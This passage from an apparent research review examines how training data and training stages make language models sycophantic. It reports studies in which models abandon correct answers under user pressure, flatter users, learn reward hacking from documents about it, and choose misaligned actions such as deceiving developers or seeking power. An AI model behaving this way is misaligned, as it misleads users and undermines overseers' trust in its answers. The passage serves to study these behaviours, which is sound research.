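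In small tests on English text, the score ranked collections correctly by how much AI text they contained, and it did nearly as well on text from a model family that the researchers had held out. The tests have not yet shown that cleaning helps. Models fine-tuned on the contaminated text were no less accurate, so there was no damage to repair, and removing too much text carried its own risk. The score also doesn't measure tone, so it could not distinguish a collection of cheerful AI reviews from one of dry AI manuals.

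Filtering pages by tone or purpose may do more to reduce approval-seeking in later models than filtering by author. FineWeb-Edu already does this to some extent, since it cuts back business pages regardless of who wrote them. A developer could also train a classifier to recognise flattery and sales talk, then remove those pages or use fewer of them. This would catch sales copy written by humans and would not require telling AI text from human text, which will probably get harder. But it could also remove sincere praise and kindness, which an assistant needs to understand.

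## Does training on engagement text change a model's manner?

Training on engagement text can change how a model answers, but no experiment has shown that it makes a model more sycophantic. In the most direct test, training on popular tweets made four models less agreeable, while training on attention-grabbing tweets made them more agreeable. People wrote nearly all of those tweets, and the researchers didn't test for sycophancy. Other experiments suggest that a model trained on another model's text can pick up its habits, but that later training often weakens or overrides them.

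### The "Brain Rot" experiment

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether junk text from social media harms language models. They took a million public posts from Twitter (now X), dated 2021 to 2023, and defined junk in two ways:

- **By engagement.** Junk tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The comparison tweets had more than 100 tokens and no engagement at all.
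- **By content.** GPT-4o mini sorted tweets into junk and high-quality ones. Its instructions listed clickbait, exaggerated claims, promotional posts and boasts about a perfect life as junk. It agreed with human judges on 76% of a sample.

Each of the four sets contained about 1.2 million tokens. The team took four models already trained as assistants, Llama 3 8B and three smaller Qwen models, and gave them further pretraining on each set. It then trained each model on 5,000 example instructions and answers to restore its ability to follow instructions.

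Training on popular tweets damaged the models' reasoning. When asked to think step by step, Llama answered 57% of a set of hard school science questions correctly after training on popular tweets, compared with 72% after ignored tweets and 77% with no tweets. Its score for finding and using information in long documents was 71 after popular tweets and 90 after ignored ones. Qwen models trained on popular tweets scored about 4 to 7 points lower on the science questions than those trained on ignored tweets.

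Most of Llama's wrong answers after training on popular tweets included no reasoning, so the model seems to have learned to reply briefly and quickly, as well as lost some ability. The tweets' length was only part of the cause. Training on tweets chosen only for being short lowered the science score by 10 points compared with long ones, and training on tweets chosen only for being popular lowered it by 17 points compared with ignored ones.

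### Less agreeable or more agreeable?

The researchers also gave the models TRAIT, a personality test that describes a situation and offers several possible responses. A higher score means the model chose responses typical of the trait more often. Each cell in the table gives the score after training on junk tweets, then the score after the comparison tweets.

| Model | Agreeableness: popular / ignored | Agreeableness: attention-grabbing / high-quality | Narcissism: popular / ignored | Narcissism: attention-grabbing / high-quality |
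|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64 / 75 | 82 / 71 | 47 / 22 | 21 / 24 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82 / 85 | 86 / 84 | 13 / 14 | 13 / 14 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 73 / 75 | 82 / 76 | 30 / 20 | 22 / 23 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 79 / 82 | 84 / 81 | 20 / 12 | 12 / 9 |

In all four models, training on popular tweets lowered agreeableness and training on attention-grabbing tweets raised it, but only Llama's score changed by more than 6 points. Narcissism rose in three of the four models after training on popular tweets, and changed little after attention-grabbing ones.

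The tone of the tweets may explain the opposite results. Popular tweets were angrier than ignored ones, and a classifier gave them an average negativity of 0.18, compared with 0.06 for ignored tweets. Features such as hashtags, exclamation marks and clickbait words were about twice as common in attention-grabbing tweets as in high-quality ones, but the attention-grabbing tweets were slightly less negative because the high-quality set included long political commentary. Xing and colleagues treat these differences as possible but unproven causes.

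If tone is the cause, the effect of engagement text depends on how its writers try to get attention. Angry posts would make a model less pleasant, and cheerful shop pages would make it more pleasant. The attention-grabbing set includes promotional posts, so it is closer to the web-crawl text that people worry about, and training on it moved the models in the expected direction. But agreeableness is a broad trait that includes warmth and cooperation, so an agreeable model could still tell the moisturiser customer to wear sunscreen.

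### How far the personality scores can be trusted

The comparison tweets also changed the models a lot. Llama's psychopathy score was 2 without any tweets and 40 after training on the ignored tweets, the supposedly harmless set. The same tweets lowered Qwen 3's psychopathy score from 22 to 1 and raised its agreeableness from 56 to 82. The tweets' tone doesn't easily explain why one model became much nastier and the other much nicer. Further pretraining on any text may disturb a finished assistant and cause part of these shifts.

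Llama scored 11 points higher on agreeableness after training on attention-grabbing tweets than after training on high-quality tweets. Without tweets, it scored 76. Attention-grabbing tweets raised the score by about 6 points and high-quality tweets lowered it by 5, so almost half of the gap comes from the drop with high-quality tweets.

Xing and colleagues checked for general effects of further pretraining by using ordinary web pages instead of tweets. Llama's score on the science questions fell from 77% to 67%, about half the fall after training on popular tweets. A random sample of tweets gave almost the same result as the web pages. These checks covered reasoning, long documents and safety, but not personality.

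The amounts of junk were also unrealistic, because the models in the table were further pretrained on only junk or only comparison tweets. When popular tweets made up 20% of the mixture, Llama's agreeableness was 75.0, compared with 75.3 with none, and its narcissism score did not change. With 20% attention-grabbing tweets, its agreeableness was 71.6, compared with 70.6 with none. Agreeableness clearly rose only when attention-grabbing tweets made up 80% or more of the mixture. A developer who mixes a little engagement text into a large training set might therefore see no change in the model's personality.

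On the other hand, the tweets amounted to less than a millionth of the 15 trillion tokens that a model like Llama 3 trains on. They had a large effect because the model was trained on them last and at a high learning rate. When the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth, the gap in long-document scores between models trained on popular tweets and those trained on ignored ones shrank from 19 points to 4.

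More instruction training repaired only some of the damage. After 50,000 examples, the model trained on popular tweets still scored 17 points below the original model on the science questions. Those examples are a lot of training compared with 1.2 million tokens of tweets, but developers of real assistants use far more, including preference training, which this experiment left out.

The tweets were also written before or shortly after ChatGPT's release, so the experiment is almost entirely about human engagement text. It doesn't show whether AI-written posts with the same tone would have the same effect. Their effect might be stronger if models also learn things from each other's text that people can't see in it.

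### Traits hidden in ordinary text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preferences by training on its seemingly unrelated outputs, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They discard every output that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a "student", another copy of the same model, on the rest. In some cases, the student then answers "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

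Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with different original weights. Their explanation is that the slight change in weights that gives a teacher model a preference for cats also affects which numbers it writes. A student with the same original weights can predict those numbers better by making a similar change, and so acquires some of the preference for cats. A student with different original weights can learn the same numbers through a different change, which need not have anything to do with cats.

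Later work shows that a shared start helps a lot but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the number experiment with small base models. They counted a run as a success if the student favoured the target animal more than any of the control students did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of runs succeeded, and the typical successful run raised the animal's probability by 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19% of runs succeeded, with a typical gain of 0.8 points.

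Skills seem to follow the same pattern. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model got better at counting letters after training on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. Nemotron, a model from another family, gained nothing from a Qwen teacher's answers (9.5% accuracy vs. 9.3% for its control). *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that this is because the internal pattern that produces a trait in one model mostly helps to predict that model's own text.

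Even within a family, the effect is unreliable. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they updated all of a model's weights, as pretraining does, instead of training a small add-on. Tang and colleagues found it with full updates in a model with 160 million parameters. The effect can also depend on the prompt. One student model trained to favor wolves mentioned them in 50% of answers when the test used the same opening instruction as its training, but in only 13% without that instruction. The untrained model mentioned them in 9%. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports essentially no effect in one of three model families.

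Hidden transfer through a web crawl is therefore probably weak, because a crawl mixes the output of many different models and a new model pretrained from scratch has new starting weights. The risk is greater when a developer trains a model on text from a closely related model, as may happen with synthetic data. Ordinary imitation does not depend on which model wrote the text, so a new model can still learn to write "You deserve it!" from the moisturiser page.

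### Sycophancy passed on through neutral answers

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that sycophancy passed between models through text that looks harmless. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer after a user objected, for example by telling the model to admit its mistake. They trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on pairs of answers to the same prompts, in which a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a small one wrote the rejected answer. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one.

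OLMo 3 gave in about 12% of the time before this training and 35% of the time afterwards. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, reduced the rate to 0.6%. Yet almost none of the answers involved a user disputing a fact, and none showed a model wrongly agreeing. Removing the examples that seemed most responsible made little difference, which suggests that the signal was spread across the whole dataset.

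This is stronger evidence than the number experiments because the trait is sycophancy and it passed from one model family to another. But the model learned from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, and pretraining on a web crawl involves no rejected answers. When Blank and colleagues had OLMo 3 only imitate preferred answers, which is closer to how a model learns from a crawl, sycophancy rose by less than half as much as with the usual preference training. That test doesn't show whether the smaller rise came from the teachers' sycophancy or from the additional training.

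The answers were also replies to users, while most AI-written text in crawls is articles and sales pages. A model might learn how to treat a user who objects from another assistant's replies, but it's less clear that it could learn this from a product description.

### Models that use another model's name

Some evidence from real products suggests that assistant replies in web data can reach users of later models. In December 2023, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, refused a request by citing OpenAI's policy, according to a screenshot described by The Hindu. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, said that the web was full of ChatGPT output and that the company had accidentally collected some of it. He called the problem "very rare" and promised to fix it in future versions, the Daily Dot reported.

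If that explanation is right, text from an earlier assistant got through xAI's filters into Grok's training data, and Grok repeated it in an answer to a user. But the text was a refusal, which is hardly an attempt to please. It was also originally a reply to a request, so Grok reused it in the same kind of situation.

Landes reports in *Musk Admits xAI Trained Grok on OpenAI Models While Suing Them* that Musk later testified that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train Grok. If this was already true of the 2023 version, Grok might have learned the refusal more directly, from answers that xAI collected on purpose.

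In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports that it pretrained its V3 base model only on web pages and e-books, and added no synthetic data. It nevertheless found pages containing many answers by OpenAI's models, and acknowledges that its model may have learned from them. This doesn't show that the material changed the model's manner.

A model getting its own name wrong is, by itself, weak evidence of copying. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) found that 7 of 27 models were confused about their identity, and often attributed this to the models making up an answer (hallucination) rather than copying. In *STEMMA* (2026), models that claimed to come from another developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These companies' models have written a lot of web text, but people have also written a lot about the companies and their models. A model that has never learned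 its own name could therefore guess "ChatGPT" from human-written news articles alone. Grok's refusal is better evidence because it included a reason as well as a name, although people also quote such refusals online.

### Text about how AI behaves

Pretraining text can also influence an assistant by describing how assistants behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. They then presented the models with situations in which an AI assistant had to choose between two actions, one of which was "misaligned", such as deceiving its developers or seeking power.

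A model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Two other versions also had AI-written documents in their training data, equal to about 1% of the text. Documents about badly behaved AIs raised the figure to 51%, and documents about well-behaved ones lowered it to 9%. On questions that had no matching documents, the original model chose the misaligned action 40% of the time. Documents about badly behaved AIs left that figure unchanged, but documents about well-behaved ones still lowered it to 6%.

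The benefit of the good examples survived post-training on about two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. But the model given bad examples throughout pretraining ended up less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. Adding bad examples only late in training caused a lasting increase in misalignment.

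These results make it plausible that 1% of the pretraining text can affect a finished assistant. They also show that more examples of a fault don't always make a model show it more. Still, the documents described AI systems in situations much like those in the test, whereas the moisturiser page doesn't mention AI. Sycophancy was only one of several topics in the questions, and the main scores combine them.

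Other researchers have found that small amounts of later training can override this kind of influence. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 190 million tokens of documents about fictional shipping dispatchers who follow a charter instead of maximising profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter when asked about it.

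If an assistant's manner works in the same way, the example answers that developers write will affect it much more than the crawl does. Every example answer has a tone, so post-training leaves little of the assistant's style to be determined by pretraining. Plain, candid answers would protect an assistant from the influence of gushing web pages, but a small number of flattering ones could undo the benefit of a carefully cleaned crawl.

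### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have pretrained matched models with and without AI-written web text and then measured their sycophancy. One obstacle is the cost of computing. Each model that Tice and colleagues pretrained took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip for AI training, and these models are far smaller than the leading ones.

Comparing assistants released before and after 2022 can't isolate the crawl's effect, because their developers changed much more than the crawl. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared how base models and finished assistants continued the same human-written passages. The assistants' continuations shared less wording with human web text than the base models' did, so post-training can create an AI-like style by itself. Yang and colleagues report that sycophancy is also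 largely in place by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and developers change the example answers used in that stage from one model to the next.

The closest experiment comes from Anthropic. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues gave pretrained models further training on documents written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One set of 150 million tokens described Claude as a model that exploits flaws in how its work is graded, and another set of 92 million tokens described it as a model that never does. The documents discussed this behaviour without showing examples of it.

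Hu and colleagues then tested for political sycophancy. In one question, a user introduces herself as a liberal politician and asks whether corporations make too much profit. After further training that rewarded only the correct answer format, models trained on documents about a cheating Claude agreed with users' politics more often, and models trained on documents about an honest Claude less often, than models trained on neither. After supervised fine-tuning on Anthropic's realistic mix of examples, neither set of documents had a significant effect. Some effects survived other kinds of post-training, but they were weaker and followed no clear pattern. The researchers present the work as preliminary, and they didn't test supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, which they expect would remove more of the effect.

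This experiment used AI-written training documents and tested for sycophancy after post-training, which are two of the things needed to answer this question. But the documents were about Claude's conduct, so the results can't show what a model would learn from product pages or viral posts.

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), researchers further pretrained six open models on web crawls from after each model's original cutoff date, then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They wanted to update the models' knowledge rather than study their manner. A sycophancy test on these models would be easy to run, but it would need matching models trained on older crawls for comparison. The researchers also used only the pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated most educational, which would have removed most sales copy.

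## At which stage of training does sycophancy arise?

Different kinds of sycophancy arise at different stages. Base models shift their answers towards a claim in the prompt, and did so before ChatGPT existed. Models seem to learn to reassure users about their conduct, and to drop a correct answer when a user objects, mostly from training on example conversations and preferences. Earlier models wrote much of that training material, so a model can learn their habits even without AI-written text from the web.

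### The older dispute

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that large pretrained models tended to agree with users' stated opinions, and that training on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. A year later, the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of their tests on OpenAI's models and found little or no sycophancy in the base models. Only the later, instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and adds that Google's larger PaLM base models also agreed with users.

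The standard explanation for sycophancy, from Sharma and colleagues (2023), is that people often prefer answers that agree with them, and reward models trained on their choices often score such answers higher. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days because it flattered users. Yang and colleagues list OpenAI's account of the withdrawal among the works that attribute sycophancy to preferences.

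Researchers could not settle the dispute by testing finished models alone. To see when a habit begins, they need checkpoints, copies of a model that its developer saved during training. Several developers now release them, and in 2026 a number of teams tested one checkpoint after another.

### Three model families, stage by stage

Yang and colleagues tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Their developers released a checkpoint after each main stage and most of the training data. The team ran three benchmarks on every checkpoint:

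- **Facts.** The model answers questions in mathematics and medicine. Another model then argues for a wrong answer, with anything from a plain denial to an invented citation. The score is the share of these arguments that turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Half of them come before the question, as a note, and half after the model's answer.
- **Opinions.** A user describes their background and beliefs and asks a related question about politics, philosophy or language research. The score is the share of answers that side with the user, so 50% is neutral.
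- **Social.** The model responds to requests for personal advice, to Reddit posts whose authors other readers had judged to be in the wrong, and to statements that contain an assumption. GPT-4o judges whether the response comforts the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the assumption.

| Benchmark and model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
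| Facts, SmolLM3 | 66% | 53% | 48% | 43% |
| Facts, OLMo 3 | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Facts, Tülu 3 | 59% | 51% | 45% | 46% |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |
| Social, SmolLM3 | 41% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| Social, OLMo 3 | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| Social, Tülu 3 | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the social benchmark, almost all of the increase had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning. On the factual benchmark, the base models did worst and fine-tuning improved them. OLMo 3's agreement with users' political opinions rose most after preference training, in a final round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (rewards for answers that a program can check). That round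 raised agreement by nearly 12 points.

The social benchmark also has a human baseline for three of the four measures behind its score: comfort and indirectness on the advice questions, and comfort on the Reddit posts. GPT-4o scored ordinary people's answers to the same questions and posts. People average about 15% on these three measures, the base models 29% to 42%, and the fine-tuned models 70% to 82%.

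The base models' figures are unreliable because the models often rambled or repeated themselves, and the team discarded incoherent responses, leaving only 15% to 48% of the total. With every response included, the base models average 16% to 24%, close to the average for people. The base models also received a plain question-and-answer prompt instead of a chat format, so some of the jump at fine-tuning may reflect a change in what the model was asked to do. But a rise from at most 42% to at least 70% in all three families is too large to attribute to formatting without further evidence.

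### Push and firmness

A model changes its answer only if a suggestion outweighs its confidence in the original answer. Yao and colleagues measured the suggestion's influence and the model's confidence separately in 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. They asked multiple-choice questions, inserted a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability of each option with and without it.

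The gap is the natural logarithm of the probability of the model's own answer divided by the probability of the suggested one. The gap before the suggestion is the model's firmness, and the amount by which the suggestion shrinks it is the push. Suppose a base model gives the correct answer, A, a probability of 0.60 and gives B 0.10. Its firmness is ln(0.60/0.10), or about 1.8. After the user suggests B, A falls to 0.30 and B rises to 0.45, so the gap becomes ln(0.30/0.45), or about −0.4. The push is about 2.2, and the model's answer changes to B.

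Suppose a finished assistant starts with 0.98 for A and 0.005 for B, a firmness of 5.3. A push of 3.5 reduces this to 1.8, so A is still about six times as likely as B. The user's claim moved the assistant further than it moved the base model, but only the base model changed its answer. A benchmark that counts changed answers would therefore rate the assistant as less sycophantic.

Post-training increased the lead of a model's top answer over the runner-up by a factor of 2 to 20, depending on the model and the question set, but mostly changed accuracy little. Released models therefore changed their answers less often than their base models in this test, although the suggestions did not generally shift their preferences any less.

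Every base model was also influenced more by credible sources, such as a professor, than by a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons between sources and wordings on four sets of questions. Post-training often widened the differences, but their direction was the same in the base and released models in 196 of 200 cases.

Any mention of an option makes it more likely as the next word, so much of the effect of the professor's claim had nothing to do with trust. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't say which option is correct, yet it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim.

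### When the user objects

The same models behaved differently in conversation. After a model had answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or another answer. The three base models that Yao and colleagues could test this way mostly kept their answers, but the post-trained models often abandoned theirs. The released models abandoned more than half of their correct answers on the questions where they had been least firm, and 6% to 52% where they had been firmest.

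Naming an alternative answer changed the models' answers even more often. "I think the answer is B" changed 12% to 52% of the post-trained models' correct answers when it came before the question, and 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to their answer. Every post-trained OLMo 2 checkpoint changed all the answers it was most certain of. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence should change its answer less often when it is more certain.

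Researchers have concluded that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining, and that giving way to an objection comes from post-training. Models already gave way to objections after supervised fine-tuning. In Tülu 3, this tendency peaked at that stage and preference training reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages and found that in most lineages, the model already gave way to user disagreement before post-training. They mostly used short moral accounts, such as one in which the narrator makes a friend cookies with peanuts instead of chocolate chips "because he is deathly allergic to nuts". They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, then compared how the model responded when the user disagreed with how it responded when the user made a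 neutral remark.

The results conflict partly because the two teams tested different things. A model has less basis for keeping a verdict someone else wrote for it than an answer it chose itself, and moral judgements have no textbook answer. Yao and colleagues' clearest result also concerns objections that don't suggest another answer. When the user did suggest one, Llama 3.1's base model gave up about half of its correct answers, however firm it had been.

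The answer may depend partly on what developers now count as pretraining. At the end of OLMo 3's first pretraining stage, a contrary opinion made the model 24 percentage points more likely to reverse its verdict. After 2,000 more training steps, the figure was 59 points. During those steps, the developers had begun mid-training, a late part of pretraining that uses selected data, and had added examples of instructions and answers. In Apertus, a Swiss model, the figure stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, then rose from 10 points to 27. K2-Horizon doesn't fit this pattern, because contrary opinions already swayed it at its first available checkpoint. Huang and Cai warn that several things change at once between checkpoints, so these results don't prove what caused any of the jumps.

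Post-training also determines which questions a model changes its answer to under pressure. Hermes 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant share a base model, but on the peanut story, a contrary opinion raised the chance of a reversal from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3 and only from 49% to 60% in Meta's assistant. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions a contrary opinion would affect most in six released models. After adjusting for how each model answered without pressure, they found that its own preference-training checkpoint explained 85% to 98% of the remaining variation, and the base model at most 15%.

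### A direction that forms early

A trait can correspond to a direction inside a model, which is a pattern of activity that researchers can strengthen or weaken. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions in 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3. They had each checkpoint write as a character called Alex, who was sycophantic in some texts and the opposite in others, and took the difference between the model's average activity in the two cases. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it writes should make its text more sycophantic.

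A usable sycophancy direction appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, after roughly 13 billion of 6 trillion tokens. The earliest directions in the study were crude, with a similarity of only about 0.3 to their final versions, where 1 means identical. Even so, directions from early in pretraining made the finished assistant more sycophantic. Results were similar for Apertus, whose earliest available checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

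An early direction shows that the model can represent sycophancy, but not that it tends to be sycophantic. A base model learns to imitate many kinds of character, so it needs some way to tell fawning from bluntness, and human writing offers plenty of examples of both. The same method found directions for evil and rudeness at about the same point in training, but having an evil direction doesn't make a base model give evil advice. Moskvoretskii and colleagues don't identify which pretraining data form the directions, so their result can't show that AI-written pages strengthened the sycophancy direction.

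Moskvoretskii and colleagues also report that preference training reduced the direction's effect in OLMo 3, which they describe as suppression. But Blank and colleagues found that the same stage made OLMo 3 give up far more correct answers. Both findings can be true, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured how much steering added to the model's ordinary level of sycophancy, and a higher ordinary level leaves less for steering to add. They also scored open-ended writing, and a model can become less fawning in tone but still give up a correct answer when someone tells it that it is wrong.

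### What this implies for web text

Most of these results are consistent if we treat sycophancy as several separate behaviours. A model can represent flattery almost from the start of pretraining, learn from ordinary text to favour claims in its prompt, and learn from example conversations to comfort users and abandon its answers. Yang and colleagues' factual benchmark mixes these behaviours, since half of its arguments come before the question. This helps explain why base models score so badly on it but keep their answers when a user objects without giving an argument.

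Language models can learn to defer to a claim from human-written text alone. Perez and colleagues' pretrained models and PaLM both showed this deference after training on text that predates ChatGPT. A simple explanation is that the models learn to predict the next word, and when a document says that a professor chose B, the rest of it usually treats B as correct. AI-written pages could strengthen this tendency.

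This kind of deference may not be an attempt to win approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 with false claims from various sources. The models followed credible outside sources more often than the user. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer adopted the source's more often than the user's. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference. If a model had learned from sales copy to please its readers, its answers would presumably change depending on who was reading.

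Web text could have more influence on social sycophancy. The base models comforted users and avoided direct advice more often than people did, at least in their coherent responses. Cheerful AI-written pages might explain some of that difference, but human self-help articles might too. Excluding incoherent responses might also have contributed, if the coherent ones happened to be more comforting.

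A modern base model is also trained on AI-written text that its developers chose. Yang and colleagues' list of sources for OLMo 3's mid-training includes reasoning transcripts from Gemini and QwQ, synthetic questions and answers, and Tülu 3's fine-tuning examples converted to plain text. If a new base model is more sycophantic than an old one, this makes it even harder to attribute the difference to the crawl.

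### Who wrote the fine-tuning examples?

Yang and colleagues say that frontier models wrote a sizable portion of the fine-tuning examples, but don't give a share. A rough count is possible because many of Tülu 3's sources have the number of examples in their names. About 485,000 of the 939,000 examples (52%) come from eight collections with model-written answers, including 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT, 50,000 mathematics solutions, and about 235,000 exercises that models wrote with invented people in mind. This count leaves out other model-written collections whose names give no size.

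People wrote the answers in a few of the sources, such as OpenAssistant, No Robots and Aya. SmolLM3's developers replaced some human answers with a model's. Five of SmolLM3's 22 fine-tuning sources, including a version of Aya, list Qwen3-32B as the model that wrote the answers.

Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each dataset activates a sycophancy direction in the finished models. In every model family, pretraining text scored lowest of all the stages, and the four highest-scoring datasets were fine-tuning sets. The human-written sources, including the human version of Aya, scored below the average for all training data in both models that used them, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The version of Aya with Qwen's answers scored above the average in SmolLM3.

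Taken alone, this suggests that model-written examples are a stronger source of sycophancy than the web, but the direction doesn't seem to measure only sycophancy. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of school mathematics problems, and a typical example has a farmer called Mr. Johnson weighing his cows. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring data tend to include named people and words such as "glad" and "fun". Adding the direction to OLMo 3 at the layer used for scoring made its answers only slightly more sycophantic. The scores may partly reflect a cheerful, model-like style, which would be closer to an approval-seeking style than to sycophancy.

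They also had the models score human replies from Reddit in the same chat format. These scored even lower than ordinary pretraining text, so the format alone doesn't produce a high score. Replies that Reddit users preferred scored only slightly higher on average than the alternatives, and were the higher-scoring reply in just 52% of pairs. In the three models' own preference data, where language models wrote the answers, the average difference between preferred and rejected answers was two to four times as large.

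The web supplies far more AI-written text than fine-tuning does. Tülu 3's fine-tuning examples amount to about half a billion tokens if they average 500 tokens each, while a 6-trillion-token web corpus contains 180 billion AI-written tokens if 3% of it is AI-written. But the fine-tuning examples come late in training, and they are replies to users, which is what an assistant has to produce. Scores on the social benchmark rose by 27 to 35 points across this stage.

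Later models therefore probably pick up more sycophancy from deliberate fine-tuning on model-written answers than from web-crawled text. Confirming this would require fine-tuning one copy of a base model on human answers and another on model-written answers to the same questions. None of the studies of training stages did this, so any set of polite, helpful answers might raise sycophancy scores about as much.

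Model-written examples also complicate Yang and colleagues' defence of preference training. ChatGPT had been through preference training before it wrote the answers that Tülu 3 learned from. If human ratings had made ChatGPT more sycophantic, Tülu 3 could learn that sycophancy during fine-tuning, and a study of Tülu 3's own stages would attribute it to fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Their study shows that a developer's own preference stage often adds little sycophancy, but it doesn't show that human preferences are harmless.

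### Preference training without human raters

Preference training no longer requires people to state a preference. OLMo 3's preference data consist of about 260,000 pairs of answers. In 125,000 of them, the preferred answer comes from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a small Qwen model. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 are longer synthetic conversations.

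Blank and colleagues showed in experiments with these pairs that sycophancy can pass through neutral-looking answers. They also tested OLMo 3's original checkpoints. The model gave up 12% of its correct answers when challenged after supervised fine-tuning, and 32% after preference training. Pairs from the two Qwen models caused most of the rise. The pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged caused less than half as large a rise as the full set.

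This method, direct preference optimisation, makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. When one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the training pushes the student towards whatever distinguishes the first writer from the second, including any difference in how readily they give way. In 15 training runs with different pairs of writers, the log ratio of the writers' rates of giving way explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate.

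Agreeing with the user didn't make an answer more likely to be preferred. About 6% of both preferred and rejected answers endorsed the user's view. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false assumption, that answer was preferred 11% of the time.

Yang and colleagues found that the same stage raised OLMo 3's sycophancy score on factual questions by only 3 points. Their test puts much more pressure on the model, with named wrong answers and invented evidence, so the fine-tuned model had less room to get worse. On the medical questions, it abandoned 87% of its correct answers before preference training and 82% afterwards. On the mathematics questions, the rate rose from 47% to 54%. Blank and colleagues used milder objections that named no alternative, such as "Are you sure?", and the fine-tuned model resisted most of them.

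Tülu 3's developers had a GPT model judge answers from a varied pool, and preference training slightly reduced the rate at which Tülu 3 gave in to users. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled. The effect of preference training on sycophancy therefore depends a great deal on where the answers come from.

### How far can post-training remove it?

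Post-training can greatly change how often a model is sycophantic. Swapping the labels on the Qwen pairs almost eliminated sycophancy in OLMo 3, but it also taught OLMo 3 to prefer a much weaker model's answers. Blank and colleagues suggest using models that are about equally sycophantic to write the answers, or drawing answers from a large pool of models, as Tülu 3's developers did.

Blank and colleagues deleted the worst examples, but this didn't reduce the effect, even when they removed 60,000 pairs. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a follow-up on the same data, reports only a slight reduction after removing 30,000 pairs. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs are enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could discard most of the dataset without weakening it.

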